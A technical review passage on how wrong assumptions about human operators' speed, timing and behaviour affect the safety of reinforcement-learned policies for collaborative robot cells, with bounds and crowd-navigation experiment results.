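
A reach can extend no farther than the length of the arm, so an engineer can allow for it with a fixed distance. That distance depends on the sensor. In DGUV's worked example, a system that detects objects as narrow as 55 mm will register an arm at the elbow, so the engineer adds 388 mm for the forearm and hand. A system that detects only objects at least 70 mm wide may miss the whole arm, so the engineer adds 850 mm. With a total response time of 0.3 s, the required separation is 0.97 m in the first case and 1.45 m in the second. The 0.25 m allowance in the earlier worked example is therefore reasonable only if the sensor tracks hands.

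Walking has no such limit, so the allowance for it has to grow with the robot's stopping time, as in the separation formula. Walking is also the less well measured of the two movements. Data comparable to the press studies, giving a distribution of walking speeds for people at work in factories, are hard to find.

Researchers who need a limit for the whole body therefore tend to borrow one. In *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, Pereira, Baumann and colleagues assumed that no part of the body moves faster than 2.0 m/s. In earlier work, they had derived limits on speed and acceleration from recordings of people making extreme movements. Such recordings are a better source for a worst case than a conventional speed, but they don't show how often people move like that at work.

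### Changed plans, haste and short cuts

An operator who moves at a normal speed can still depart from the model by switching to a different task. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that most methods for predicting a person's goal assume that it stays the same throughout the task. In its example, a mason lays bricks while a robot mixes mortar and fetches sand. A rainstorm drives the crew indoors to put up drywall, and the site is too noisy for anyone to tell the robot. The robot can find out only by observing that the mason now reaches for screws.

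A change of goal may stay invisible for a while, because the same action can serve several goals. In Ghose and colleagues' cooking task, someone chopping vegetables might be making a salad or a stew. Their robot infers a switch only when the person's recent actions no longer fit any single recipe. The corridor in Marzi's packing cell creates the same ambiguity because it leads to both the store and the workbench. Ghose and colleagues write that people change their minds frequently, which is plausible, but experiments in a kitchen with 30 recipes cannot show how often this happens in a factory.

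Stepping back in for a dropped part is also a changed goal, and it is particularly awkward because the operator has just left, which is a cue for the robot to resume. The press studies help estimate how fast people reach back in, but not how often. Jensen notes that nobody knows how many after-reaches to expect in 100,000 press cycles, or how many of them get as far as the die. The pallet cell described earlier provides one count for a shared robot task, with an unexpected entry in four of thirty runs. With so few runs, the true rate could easily be half that or twice it.

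There is even less evidence on haste. ISHN's *How to prevent power press hand amputations* mentions a NIOSH experiment suggesting that operators may be more likely to start the press by accident as the cycling rate rises. If the same is true of cobots, time pressure leads to mistakes as well as faster walking, and a simulated operator who only walks faster would leave out the mistakes.

People also respond to the protection itself. DGUV and its research institute, IFA, had test subjects do assembly work beside a robot and a turntable in virtual reality, with a three-dimensional detection zone around the hazard. Cautious subjects kept an extra distance from the edge of the zone. Others optimised their routes and accepted that they would sometimes enter it, provided this did not reduce productivity much. A virtual robot cannot hurt anyone, so the study may overstate how readily people would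 enter the zone around a real one. But the condition about productivity suggests that how often operators enter the zone depends partly on how much a stop slows their work, which in turn depends on the robot.

DGUV also warns against zones with corners that protrude into the path a person would naturally take. It expects a cone-shaped zone, which is widest near the floor, to detect legs early and cause more unwanted stops, each of which gives operators a reason to bypass the protection. Floor markings combined with warning areas reduced intrusions in the study, but DGUV suggests marking the zone at height as well because people may find floor markings alone insufficient for orientation. None of this evidence measures how often operators in real cells defeat a safeguard, and those who do have little reason to report it.

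### Changes with experience

Pereira and colleagues brought 28 people aged 22 to 30 into the laboratory on three separate days, whereas participants in most studies of industrial robots and people encounter the robot only once. Each participant did a children's jigsaw puzzle twelve times, fetching the pieces one by one from beside a moving robot arm. For 15 of them, the arm slowed down only as much as necessary to stop before contact. For the other 13, it stopped whenever they entered a fixed zone around its workspace.

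Over the twelve trials, the time people needed to complete the puzzle fell by 22% in the group with the slowing robot and by 25% in the group with the stopping robot. Nobody had told them to hurry, and they had no production target. The improvement is mostly practice at the puzzle, but a factory task also involves practice. Completion times also differed a good deal between participants. With the slowing robot, the median was 137 s, and the middle half of the times spanned 37 s.

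The robot's idle time also fell, by 14% and 11%, but the median idle time grew relative to the median completion time. It rose from about 25% of that time on the first day to 28% on the last with the slowing robot, and from 40% to 47% with the stopping robot, probably because people made the same number of trips to the robot in less time. A schedule that suits newcomers may therefore suit them less well after a few days, which is a problem for any operator model built from first-day recordings.

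Participants felt safer after twelve trials than after one, both with the robot that stopped and with the one that slowed. The two groups did not differ significantly after the first trial, but by the end, those with the stopping robot felt safer than those with the slowing one (p = 0.01). Participants' understanding of the robot's movements improved significantly only with the slowing robot. The questionnaires on trust, satisfaction and comfort were too inconsistent to support any conclusion.

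One participant reported that when the robot moved to one side, they tried to take pieces from the other. The robot chose its next position at random so that people could not learn a pattern. A real cobot repeats its work and would be much easier to anticipate, but an operator who relies on its pattern is worse off than a newcomer when the robot does something different.

Feeling safer might also lead people to stand closer or look up less often, but this experiment measured only times and questionnaire answers, so it could not show whether that happens. Pereira and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had become used to a robot's approach distances and directions after their second encounter. They also note that there is little long-term research on industrial work beside robots. This experiment lasted three days and its arm never moved faster than 0.43 m/s, so the results may not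 hold for operators after a year of shifts.

### Which departures to expect

Some departures are common enough to treat as normal operation. People work at different paces and get faster with practice, so a single constant speed such as Marzi's 0.7 m/s will be wrong for almost everyone some of the time. They also enter at times the task model excludes, and some take shortcuts when the consequences are minor. The evidence comes from laboratory students, virtual-reality subjects and one demonstration cell, but it is consistent, and an engineer could check each departure in a new cell within days.

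Operators may occasionally run, fall, reach at over 3 m/s, linger in the protected space or be joined by a second person. These events are rare but foreseeable. ISO lists the possible presence of somebody between the safeguard and the hazard among the factors to consider when positioning a protective device. If a person can stand entirely inside the protected space, the standard also requires measures against an unexpected restart while they are there. These requirements suggest that such events do happen, but they don't include the frequencies needed to simulate them.

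The largest gaps in the data concern ordinary behaviour rather than accidents. Researchers lack good workplace data on how fast operators walk and accelerate towards a robot, how long they linger, how often a colleague joins them, and how closely they watch an arm they have worked beside for a year. The best measurements are of hand movements at presses, which stay in one place, so those studies could not show whether people reach as fast towards a moving arm.

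## How a wrong assumption makes a learned policy unsafe

Many differences between real and simulated operators are harmless. If an operator stays in the store longer than the simulator assumes, nobody is in danger, but an operator who returns ten seconds early may walk into the arm's path. Engineers have to measure how much a given difference changes the risk to tell such cases apart.

### Sensitivity to the operator model

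Sensitivity is the change in the probability of an unsafe event when the operator model changes and the policy stays fixed. If $M$ is the operator model used in training, $M'$ a different one, $\pi$ the trained policy and $U_H$ the occurrence of an unsafe event within $H$ steps, then

$$\Delta = P_{\pi,M'}(U_H) - P_{\pi,M}(U_H)$$

The policy has to stay fixed because retraining it on $M'$ would test the training method instead. The sensitivity can be negative, for example if real operators keep further away from the arm than simulated ones. A low sensitivity doesn't make a policy safe, since a policy that endangers every operator equally has a sensitivity of zero.

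The result depends on what counts as unsafe. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, fix the robot system and vary only the worker. They score the risk at each moment as

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v_R < v_{crit} \\ e^{-d} & \text{if } v_R \ge v_{crit} \text{ and } d > 0 \\ 1 + F_c/F_{max} & \text{if } v_R \ge v_{crit} \text{ and } d = 0 \end{cases}$$

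where $v_R$ is the robot's speed, $v_{crit}$ a threshold of typically 0.25 m/s, $d$ the distance to the worker, $F_c$ the estimated contact force and $F_{max}$ the limit for that part of the body. An approach that ends in a protective stop scores below 1, a contact scores above 1, and a contact that exceeds the force limit scores above 2. The score has a blind spot, because an arm slower than the threshold counts as harmless even while it presses a hand against a fixture.

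Huck and colleagues simulated a cell in which a worker carries parts to a robot and a driverless vehicle takes the finished ones away. The worker performs six steps per cycle, which allows 4,096 sequences, of which 266 are feasible. The search varied the sequence, the worker's walking speed and where the worker put the part down. With 500 simulation runs, it found on average 34 sequences that could lead to a contact above 70% of the force limit, while a random search found 27. The hazardous sequences differed from the intended one by about three basic errors, such as skipping a step or swapping two. The researchers had deliberately built safety flaws into the cell, so the results show that the search works but not how common such flaws are.

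A search like this looks for the operator with the highest sensitivity, who may be very rare. Another option is to vary one number and measure how the outcome changes. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014) is an early example. Its simulated person took a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise copied a real test subject. As $\epsilon$ rose, the policy from an established training method fell further behind the policy from the paper's proposed method. The paper measured reward rather than safety, but the same procedure works for either.

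Tests involving objects rather than people suggest that a sensitivity measured in simulation can show which policy is more fragile without giving a usable accident rate. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot manipulation, compared three learned policies in simulation and on a real arm, with 30 simulated and 30 real trials of each policy in each of four matched settings. Simulated and real success rates correlated strongly (r = 0.91), and the policies ranked in the same order of safety in simulation as on the real arm in all four settings. But the rates of safety violations showed no association (r = 0.09). Some of this may be noise, since 30 trials leave a standard error of up to nine percentage points, though the success rates came from equally few trials yet still correlated. The unsafe behaviours seen in simulation, such as knocking an object over before opening a drawer, also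 occurred on the real arm.

### Mismatch and other faults

An unsafe event beside a real operator need not come from the operator model. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, write the person as a separate part of the simulator's transition rule. In their notation, slightly simplified, the rule from the first section becomes

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{h} p_M(h \mid s)\; P_{joint}(s' \mid s, a, h)$$

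where $h$ is the person's action, $p_M$ is the operator model and $P_{joint}$ describes what happens physically once both have acted. Mismatch is an error in $p_M$. If the arm brakes more slowly than the simulator assumes because it carries a heavy part, the error is in $P_{joint}$. If a scanner places the operator 20 cm too far away, both factors may be correct, but the policy receives the wrong $s$. A badly chosen reward leaves all of these intact and trains the policy to do the wrong thing.

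One way to test whether mismatch caused an unsafe event is to imagine retraining the policy with a perfect operator model. If the event would still happen, mismatch did not cause it. For example, mismatch did not cause the 19.8 safety halts per order under Marzi's greedy scheduler. The operators behaved exactly as in training, and the halts came from a reward without a proximity penalty.

Errors in the simulator's assumed stopping time and walking speed can make each other worse. If the arm takes 0.1 s longer to stop than the simulator assumes, an operator walking at 0.7 m/s gets 7 cm closer in that extra time, but one walking at 1.6 m/s gets 16 cm closer.

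### Distance

In the separation formula, the operator's speed appears only in the distance the operator covers before the robot is at rest. For a given robot speed, therefore,

$$\frac{dS_p}{dv_h} = T_r + T_s$$

If the reaction and stopping times add up to 0.5 s, each extra 0.1 m/s of walking speed adds 5 cm to the required distance. The operator's movement accounts for 0.35 m of that distance at the 0.7 m/s of Marzi's simulated operator, 0.80 m at the conventional 1.6 m/s and 1.00 m at 2.0 m/s. A gap that was just sufficient in Marzi's simulator would therefore be 45 cm too small for someone walking at 1.6 m/s.

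The policy cannot learn to allow for this from Marzi's reward. The reward compares the distance with a fixed threshold, so the policy receives no penalty for a position just outside the threshold, whether the operator is standing still or walking towards the arm.

The separation monitor in that cell also uses fixed distances and stops the arm when the operator is 0.5 m away. An operator walking at 0.7 m/s covers that distance in 0.71 s, while one walking at 1.6 m/s covers it in 0.31 s. The arm has to react and stop within that time. Whether it can depends on how much the monitor has already slowed it, which the policy does not affect.

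### Timing

A scheduler that works with tasks of 20 s or more depends mainly on when the operator will arrive. In Marzi's cell, an operator who has just loaded empty crates may next fetch components. The walk from the crate loading point to the store takes 14.5 s and the walk back to the workbench takes 6.0 s, for a total of 20.5 s. At 0.7 m/s, the route is about 14.4 m long, which an operator walking at 1.6 m/s would cover in about 9 s.

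Suppose the robot starts a task lasting $D$ seconds just as the operator sets off on a route of $L$ metres, walking at $v$ metres per second. The operator is then back at the workbench for the last $D - L/v$ seconds of the task. The table uses the nominal task times and ignores the time spent picking up components.

| Robot task | Duration | Overlap at 0.7 m/s | Overlap at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
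| Change gripper | 20.0 s | None | 11.0 s |
| Move an empty crate to the rack | 22.0 s | 1.5 s | 13.0 s |
| Move a component into a box | 25.7 s | 5.2 s | 16.7 s |

An overlap in time causes a conflict only if the arm is near the operator. The component task is the most exposed because the arm works where the operator delivers. A policy trained at 0.7 m/s could learn not to start that task when the operator leaves, since even the simulated operator returns before it ends. The policy could also learn that a gripper change is always safe at that moment, which is wrong for a faster operator if the tool changer is close to the bench.

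Slow operators can cause conflicts too, because they may still be at the bench when the arm arrives. Suppose an operator has just delivered components and no box needs its lid. Marzi's simulated operator pauses for 1.5 s and walks away, so 5 s after the delivery they are about 2.5 m from the bench. A task that brings the arm to the bench at that moment was safe in every training episode of this kind, but it is unsafe if the operator stays for half a minute to answer a colleague's question. Training only with faster operators would not prepare the policy for this.

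### When observing the operator helps

It is tempting to think that a policy which observes the operator will simply correct for a wrong model. It can do so only if it can still change what the robot does. If the operator's real speed differs from the assumed speed by $\Delta v$ and the policy cannot act again for a time $\tau$, the error in the operator's predicted position grows to

$$\Delta x = \Delta v \cdot \tau$$

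If the operator's velocity differs from the training model's by 0.9 m/s, a policy that commands the arm ten times a second has the operator's position wrong by 9 cm before its next action. For a scheduler committed to a 22 s task, the error can reach 19.8 m, so the operator could be anywhere in the cell. More accurate cameras would not help the scheduler, because it cannot use what they record until the robot finishes its task.

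Marzi's exception for waiting only partly solves this. The robot stops waiting as soon as the operator is more than 1.7 m away, and the policy may then start a task of more than 20 s. If the operator notices a dropped screw at that moment and turns back at 1.6 m/s, they are within half a metre of the arm after 0.75 s, assuming the arm has not moved. The policy had the operator's accurate, current position when it made its decision, but no simulated operator ever turned back, so training did not teach it that an operator 1.7 m away might return.

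A policy's input also has to include the relevant quantity, and Marzi's policy does not receive the operator's speed. An engineer could add that input, but training at a single speed would not teach the policy to respond to different speeds.

Faroni and colleagues describe a common design in which a proactive layer plans ahead using a prediction of what the person will do, and a reactive layer adjusts the robot's motion during execution. The reactive layer can compensate for a bad prediction because it acts on new measurements many times a second. In Marzi's cell, the reactive layer is the separation monitor, so the operator's protection during a 22 s task depends on the monitor alone.

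### How far the probability can change

A result from reinforcement learning theory gives an upper bound on how much a wrong operator model can change the probability of an unsafe event. It uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Suppose that in every state, the total variation distance between the next-state distributions with the simulated and the real operator is at most $e$.

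Now imagine two copies of the cell running side by side, one with each operator, under the same policy. As long as the copies are in the same state, their next-state distributions overlap by at least $1 - e$. One can therefore pair the random draws so that both copies move to the same next state with probability at least $1 - e$. The probability that they are still together after $H$ steps is at least $(1-e)^H$. Until they separate, an unsafe event happens in both or in neither. The probabilities can therefore differ only because of runs that separate:

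$$|\Delta| \le 1 - (1-e)^H$$

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves the same limit for the distribution of states after a given number of steps. The result covers an event at any point in the run if the state includes a flag that stays on once the event has happened.

With $e = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, the bound is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. An operator who departs from the model in one step out of a hundred has an $e$ of at most 0.01, so even rare departures allow a large change in risk. A hundred steps last about 37 minutes for a scheduler with 22 s tasks, but only 10 s for a policy that acts ten times a second.

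No better bound is possible without further information, as Lobel and Parr show with an example that can be adapted to a cobot cell. Suppose the simulated operator never enters at a bad moment, the real operator has a 1% chance of doing so at each step, and the policy causes an accident whenever the operator does. The probability of an accident within 100 steps is then zero with the simulated operator and about 63% with the real one.

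Most policies are not that fragile, and a slightly finer version of the argument takes this into account. If $D$ means that the two copies have separated, then

$$\Delta \le P(D) \cdot P(\text{unsafe event after separating} \mid D)$$

If only one separated run in a hundred leads to an unsafe event, the increase is at most 0.63 percentage points. The share of runs that separate depends mainly on how often people depart from the model, and the share of those that become unsafe depends largely on how well the policy handles these departures.

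Similar bounds exist for the expected total reward. The original simulation lemma adds up the errors of all steps as if each step could misplace additional probability, so over long horizons its bound exceeds the largest possible error. For example, with $e = 0.01$, rewards between 0 and 1 and Marzi's discount factor of 0.995, the total reward cannot exceed 200, so neither can the error, but the original lemma gives an error bound of 398. Lobel and Parr's version gives 133, which is below the maximum but still too large to be reassuring.

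### Where the bound promises nothing

The bound suits rare departures from an otherwise accurate model but is useless for a constant difference in speed. In a time step of a tenth of a second, an operator at 0.70 m/s moves 7.0 cm and one at 0.71 m/s moves 7.1 cm. If both speeds are exactly constant, the two models never predict the same next position. The total variation distance is therefore 1, and the bound allows the probability of an accident to rise from 0 to 100%, although a difference of one millimetre per step is usually harmless. This happens because total variation depends on how often the predictions differ, not on how far apart they are. The distance and timing calculations are more informative for differences in speed.

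Habits also make the bound large. Marzi's simulated operator chooses between two available tasks with equal probability. A real operator who always closes boxes first differs from this by 0.5 at each choice, so the bound reaches 97% after five choices. That operator might be easier to work around than the simulated one, but the bound is calculated without any information about the arm, so it counts every departure as potentially harmful.

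The requirement that $e$ hold in every state is stricter than necessary. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses the difference in expected reward as a sum of single-step errors along the paths that the policy produces in the real environment, so errors in states that never occur there contribute nothing. For example, if the arm always stays at the opposite end of the table from the operator, a wrong model of how people duck under a moving arm won't affect safety. But training determines which states occur, and it tends to steer the policy towards some of the worst ones.

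### Optimisation removes unpenalised slack

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they call the simulation optimisation bias. Suppose ten schedules are equally good in reality, but the simulator misjudges the time each one takes by a random error with a standard deviation of one minute. The schedule that looks best will on average seem about 1.5 minutes faster than it is, because choosing the best result also selects the luckiest error. In general,

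$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta} \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta)\big] \ge 0$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $J$ is its true performance and $\hat{J}_n$ is its average performance over $n$ simulated variants. Training searches through far more than ten options, so it has many opportunities to find one that benefits from the simulator's mistakes.

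Muratore and colleagues studied a ball balancer and a pole on a cart, with no people involved. Their inequality also assumes that the simulated variants come from the correct distribution, whereas an operator model may be wrong in every variant. But the same mechanism applies to operator models. In Marzi's reward, waiting an extra 5 s lowers the total by 0.15, and breaching the safe distance lowers it by 10. The extra wait therefore raises the expected reward if it makes a breach less likely by more than 1.5 percentage points. This threshold is somewhat lower if one counts the rewards lost when the episode ends.

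A 5 s buffer might well prevent further breaches with real operators, whose arrival times vary. But the simulated operator always takes exactly 20.5 s for the trip, so if the arm is clear by then, extra waiting prevents no further breaches on that trip. It only lowers the reward, so training removes it. The policy keeps some caution because the operator's next task is random, but that caution doesn't protect against an early arrival. An engineer writing the schedule by hand would probably have left a few seconds to spare out of habit.

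A wrong model can also help. Jiang and colleagues trained policies for driving and for taking an object from a person's hand, each against a single simulated human model, and tested them against several others. Even when the test behaviour is known, training on a different behaviour can give better results. One possible explanation is that a more erratic partner forces a policy to be more careful. The finding means that realism alone is a poor guide to choosing an operator model, but it doesn't show that unrealistic operators make a cobot safer, because both tasks were simulated and the measure was reward.

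### Unfamiliar states give unreliable outputs

A neural network produces an action for any input, even one unlike anything in training, and its output does not show when that action is a guess. When an operator behaves in a new way, the cell can enter combinations of positions, stock levels and goals that never came up in the simulator, so the policy's choices there are untested. A poor choice can then move the cell even further from the states covered in training.

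Marzi's training procedure leaves one such gap that is particularly bad. Episodes end at the first breach of the safe distance, so the policy gets no training on what to do after one. An action mask removes actions that are impossible in the current state, such as fetching a component from an empty area, but it checks only grippers, stock and free space, not the operator's position. If the next decision comes while the operator is still beside the arm, the policy can choose any task that the stock and the gripper allow.

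Some departures from the training data make a learned policy less safe than others. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024) tested a learned policy with two simulated people who behaved differently from those in the training data. One was stubborn and never changed their goal in response to the robot. The other was adversarial and always chose the goal that the robot seemed to be heading for. The policy coped with the stubborn person about as well as with someone who behaved as in the training data, but it collided more often with the adversarial person. According to the paper, the prediction model still covered the stubborn person's behaviour to some extent, whereas the adversarial person sometimes did the opposite of what the model's training data contained.

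Some operators get in a robot's way by accident, though few do so deliberately. If an operator and a robot both prefer to start with the fullest box, they will keep choosing the same one. This conflict would occur only occasionally while training a policy with an operator who picks tasks at random, but it would happen all day beside an operator who shares the robot's preference.

### Operators adapt to the deployed policy

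Even a perfect model of today's operators can become wrong, because the robot's policy can change how they move. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies this problem in general terms. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the transition rule $P$ is the same whichever policy the designer deploys, but in the performative version the rule depends on the policy and is written $P_\pi$. A designer who records operators beside the old robot and trains a new policy on those recordings has learned $P_{old}$, but the new policy will run in $P_{new}$.

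People are unlikely to change overnight. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models an environment that depends on its own previous behaviour as well as on the policy, so it adjusts gradually. This seems closer to a factory, where operators might take weeks to discover that an arm always gives way. A safety test in the first week would then measure a sensitivity that no longer holds in the third month.

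The jigsaw experiment described earlier gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. People working beside the arm that slowed down for them cut their completion times by 22% over twelve trials. If operators in Marzi's cell shortened their 20.5 s trip by the same proportion, they would be back after 16 s, and the overlap with the 22 s crate task would grow from 1.5 s to 6 s. This is only an illustration, because getting faster at a puzzle with practice is not the same as walking faster.

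One remedy is to record the operators again and retrain the policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* proves that repeated retraining settles on a stable policy under certain conditions, mainly that the environment responds smoothly to changes in the policy. A stable policy is the best response to the behaviour it produces, but *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that it need not be the best policy overall. For example, operators may learn to cut across the path of a robot that always yields, and retraining on their new behaviour would make the robot yield even more. Operators might instead walk around a robot that held a predictable course and stopped only when necessary, but retraining might never reach that policy.

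No one has tested this theory in a cobot cell, and it is doubtful that its smoothness condition holds there. An operator who learns that one corner of the cell does not trigger the scanner may change their route completely from one day to the next.

### Injury risk and lost production

Mismatch can injure someone mainly when it also breaks the assumptions of the protection beneath the policy. In Marzi's cell, a policy trained on wrong assumptions about the operator sends the arm to the wrong place, and the separation monitor slows or stops it. The resulting delay is modest. His greedy scheduler was halted about every 74 s and still finished its orders sooner than the careful one. A lingering operator could cause a longer delay, because the arm cannot finish its task while someone stands within half a metre of it, and the policy cannot choose another task until the arm finishes.

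The table shows this for a policy trained on operators moving at 0.7 m/s. The policy runs above a monitor with the settings of the first worked example, an assumed operator speed of 1.6 m/s and an allowance of 0.25 m for errors.

| What the operator does | Does the monitor's assumption hold? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Walks at 1.6 m/s | Yes | More stops |
| Does tasks in an unexpected order | Yes | More stops |
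| Stays at the bench for a long time | Yes | A long stop |
| Walks at 2.0 m/s | No, but the allowance for errors just covers it | A stop with about 3 cm to spare |
| Jogs at 3 m/s | No | Contact with a moving arm |
| Reaches in at 3.5 m/s | No | Contact, mostly from the hand's own speed |

Whether contact injures the operator depends on the force, the part of the body hit and whether the arm traps it against something. But a cell that relies on keeping the operator and the arm apart may have no limits on contact force, and a gripper holding a sharp part can cause injury even at low speed.

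Even when the monitor works as designed, the policy affects the risk of injury because it determines how often the monitor has to halt the arm. Suppose that in one of every 10,000 halts, the operator moves too fast for the monitor and touches the arm before it stops. With 0.5 halts per order, as in Marzi's tests, this would happen about once every 8,900 hours of work. If mismatch raised the number of halts per order to the greedy scheduler's 19.8, it would happen about once every 200 hours. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but the ratio between the two results does not depend on it.

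That calculation also assumes that the extra halts are no more dangerous than the usual ones. They may well be more dangerous, because an operator in a hurry more often moves in ways the policy does not predict and is also more likely to exceed the speed the monitor assumes.

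## Experiments in which people depart from the training model

The clearest measurements of mismatch come from mobile robots that drive through crowds. Researchers have measured how sensitive these robots' policies are by changing the simulated pedestrians after training, although a small wheeled robot has little in common with a cobot arm.

### Faster pedestrians

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 20 people and one robot, each heading for a random goal in a 12 m square. The robot is a disc with a radius of 0.2 m and a top speed of 1.0 m/s. The people avoid one another using a rule called ORCA, often change goals on the way, and ignore the robot. The robot's policy earns 10 points for reaching its goal, loses 20 for a collision, and earns small rewards for progress.

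The policy also receives a forecast of where each person will be over the next five time steps. Yao and colleagues drew a circle around each forecast position, with an error radius that grows when recent forecasts for that person have been wrong. Training penalizes the robot for entering the nearest of these circles and holds the average penalty per episode close to a set limit. The robot therefore learns to keep further away from people who are hard to predict.

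With the pedestrians used in training, the best version reached its goal in 96.93% of episodes and collided in 2.93%, averaged over three copies of the policy trained from different random seeds. A successful trip took about 17.5 s, so even this version collided roughly once every ten minutes of driving.

In separate tests, Yao and colleagues then let 20% of the pedestrians walk at up to 2.0 m/s, replaced ORCA with a "social force" rule under which people repel one another, and had people walk in tight groups. Each cell of the table gives three percentages: episodes in which the robot reached its goal, episodes with a collision, and time the robot spent where a person was about to walk.

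| Robot's method | Training pedestrians | Some faster | Social force rule | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social force (fixed rules) | 15.6 / 21.4 / 3.8 | 12.2 / 19.1 / 5.3 | 12.1 / 6.7 / 1.6 | 2.6 / 97.4 / 23.6 |
| ORCA (fixed rules) | 67.8 / 27.5 / 1.1 | 60.3 / 35.0 / 3.0 | 92.6 / 4.9 / 0.7 | 49.4 / 46.7 / 20.5 |
| Model-predictive control (plans ahead, not learned) | 73.8 / 25.5 / 11.9 | 49.8 / 49.8 / 19.7 | 89.8 / 10.0 / 8.6 | 69.1 / 29.8 / 24.1 |
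| SafeCrowdNav (earlier learned method) | 89.1 / 10.9 / 14.1 | 69.7 / 30.3 / 20.2 | 91.3 / 8.7 / 10.9 | 75.7 / 24.3 / 26.8 |
| CrowdNav++ (earlier learned method) | 86.1 / 13.8 / 6.6 | 73.2 / 26.7 / 12.4 | 92.5 / 7.5 / 6.5 | 81.8 / 18.1 / 9.1 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 92.7 / 7.3 / 10.6 | 74.2 / 25.8 / 18.2 | 95.7 / 4.3 / 10.0 | 71.1 / 28.9 / 20.2 |
| The same, with error radius as input | 94.1 / 5.9 / 8.8 | 77.0 / 23.0 / 15.8 | 97.4 / 2.6 / 8.1 | 83.1 / 16.9 / 12.7 |
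| Error radius and cost, simple forecasts | 96.0 / 3.7 / 2.4 | 87.1 / 12.8 / 5.3 | 98.5 / 1.4 / 2.0 | 94.5 / 5.4 / 3.0 |
| Error radius and cost, learned forecasts | 96.9 / 2.9 / 2.7 | 87.2 / 12.8 / 6.8 | 99.0 / 1.0 / 2.7 | 94.1 / 5.7 / 3.6 |

Only four of the 20 people could walk faster, yet the best policy's collision rate more than quadrupled. Its sensitivity, as defined earlier, was 9.8 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for plain reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from penalizing the robot for entering the circles, while giving the policy the error radius as an extra input helped only slightly. The policy also took longer per trip than plain reinforcement learning, which needed only 12.9 s with the training pedestrians. When Yao and colleagues tripled the cost limit, trips became about 30% shorter and the collision rate rose from 2.8% to 6.2%, so ordinary caution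 accounts for much of the protection.

Every method was safer with social force pedestrians than with the ORCA pedestrians used in training, even though changing the pedestrians' rule is a large departure by any statistical measure. ORCA pedestrians turn more sharply and pass closer to one another, so the methods had been trained on the more difficult people.

The effect of groups varied widely between policies. CrowdNav++ collided in 18.1% of episodes on average, but the standard deviation across its three trained copies was 15.2 percentage points. Someone who trained and tested only one copy could have concluded that the method handles groups well or very badly.

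The social force robot collided slightly less often when some people walked faster, but this low sensitivity did not make it useful. It reached its goal in only 12% of episodes and mostly ran out of time.

### People who do not make way

Yao and colleagues also tested the assumption about how people respond to the robot. They trained one set of policies with pedestrians who avoid the robot and another with pedestrians who ignore it, then tested each set with both kinds. The table gives the collision rates.

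| | Tested with people who avoid the robot | Tested with people who ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with people who avoid the robot | 0.93% | 49.52% |
| Trained with people who ignore it | 0.08% | 2.93% |

A policy trained only with pedestrians who make way hit someone in half of all episodes when the pedestrians stopped making way. The same method lost 48.6 points in this test, compared with 9.8 points when a fifth of the pedestrians became faster, but this test changed the behaviour of every pedestrian.

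Because the researchers trained policies for both kinds of people, it is possible to work out how much of the increase is due to mismatch. Let $q(A,B)$ be the collision rate of a policy trained with people of type $A$ and tested with people of type $B$. Then

$$q(A,B) - q(A,A) = \big[q(A,B) - q(B,B)\big] + \big[q(B,B) - q(A,A)\big]$$

The first bracket is the mismatch, the part that training with people of type $B$ would have removed. The second is the extra difficulty of type $B$ even for a policy trained with them. With the figures above, mismatch accounts for 46.6 points and extra difficulty for only 2.0.

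This calculation cannot be done for the speed test, because Yao and colleagues report no policy trained with fast pedestrians. Such training would probably not prevent every collision, since a robot limited to 1.0 m/s cannot always get out of the way of someone who walks at 2.0 m/s and ignores it.

For a cobot, the result supports training with simulated operators who ignore the arm, as in Marzi's packing cell, because the policy then cannot learn to rely on people stepping aside. The policy trained with pedestrians who ignore the robot was also the safer one among people who avoid it, so the pessimistic assumption did not increase collisions in this simulator.

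### People who speed up midway

In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) built on this work in a very similar simulator. They replaced the circles with ellipses because forecast errors are often larger in one direction than in another. They also changed the training so that the weight on safety depends on the worst 5% of episodes instead of the average.

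Li and colleagues trained their method with pedestrians who walked at 0.8 to 1.2 m/s. In one test, three quarters of the pedestrians sped up partway through the episode, from 0.8 to 1.8 times their normal speed. The method's collision rate rose from 2.24% to 24.32%. Yao and colleagues' method, which Li and colleagues retested, rose from 2.72% to 30.08%, and CrowdNav++ rose from 12.40% to 45.84%. These increases are much larger than in the earlier speed test, probably because far more pedestrians sped up and did so after the robot had chosen its route.

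The ellipses contributed little to the improvement. With circles and the same new training, the collision rate was 25.12%, and the 0.8-point difference from ellipses is well within the variation between test runs. Attention to the worst episodes seems to have mattered more. But when 11 or 12 people crossed the robot's path from opposite sides, ellipses lowered the collision rate from 25.52% to 21.36%. The crossing test also changed walking speed, to 1.75–1.85 m/s, so it cannot separate the effects of route and speed.

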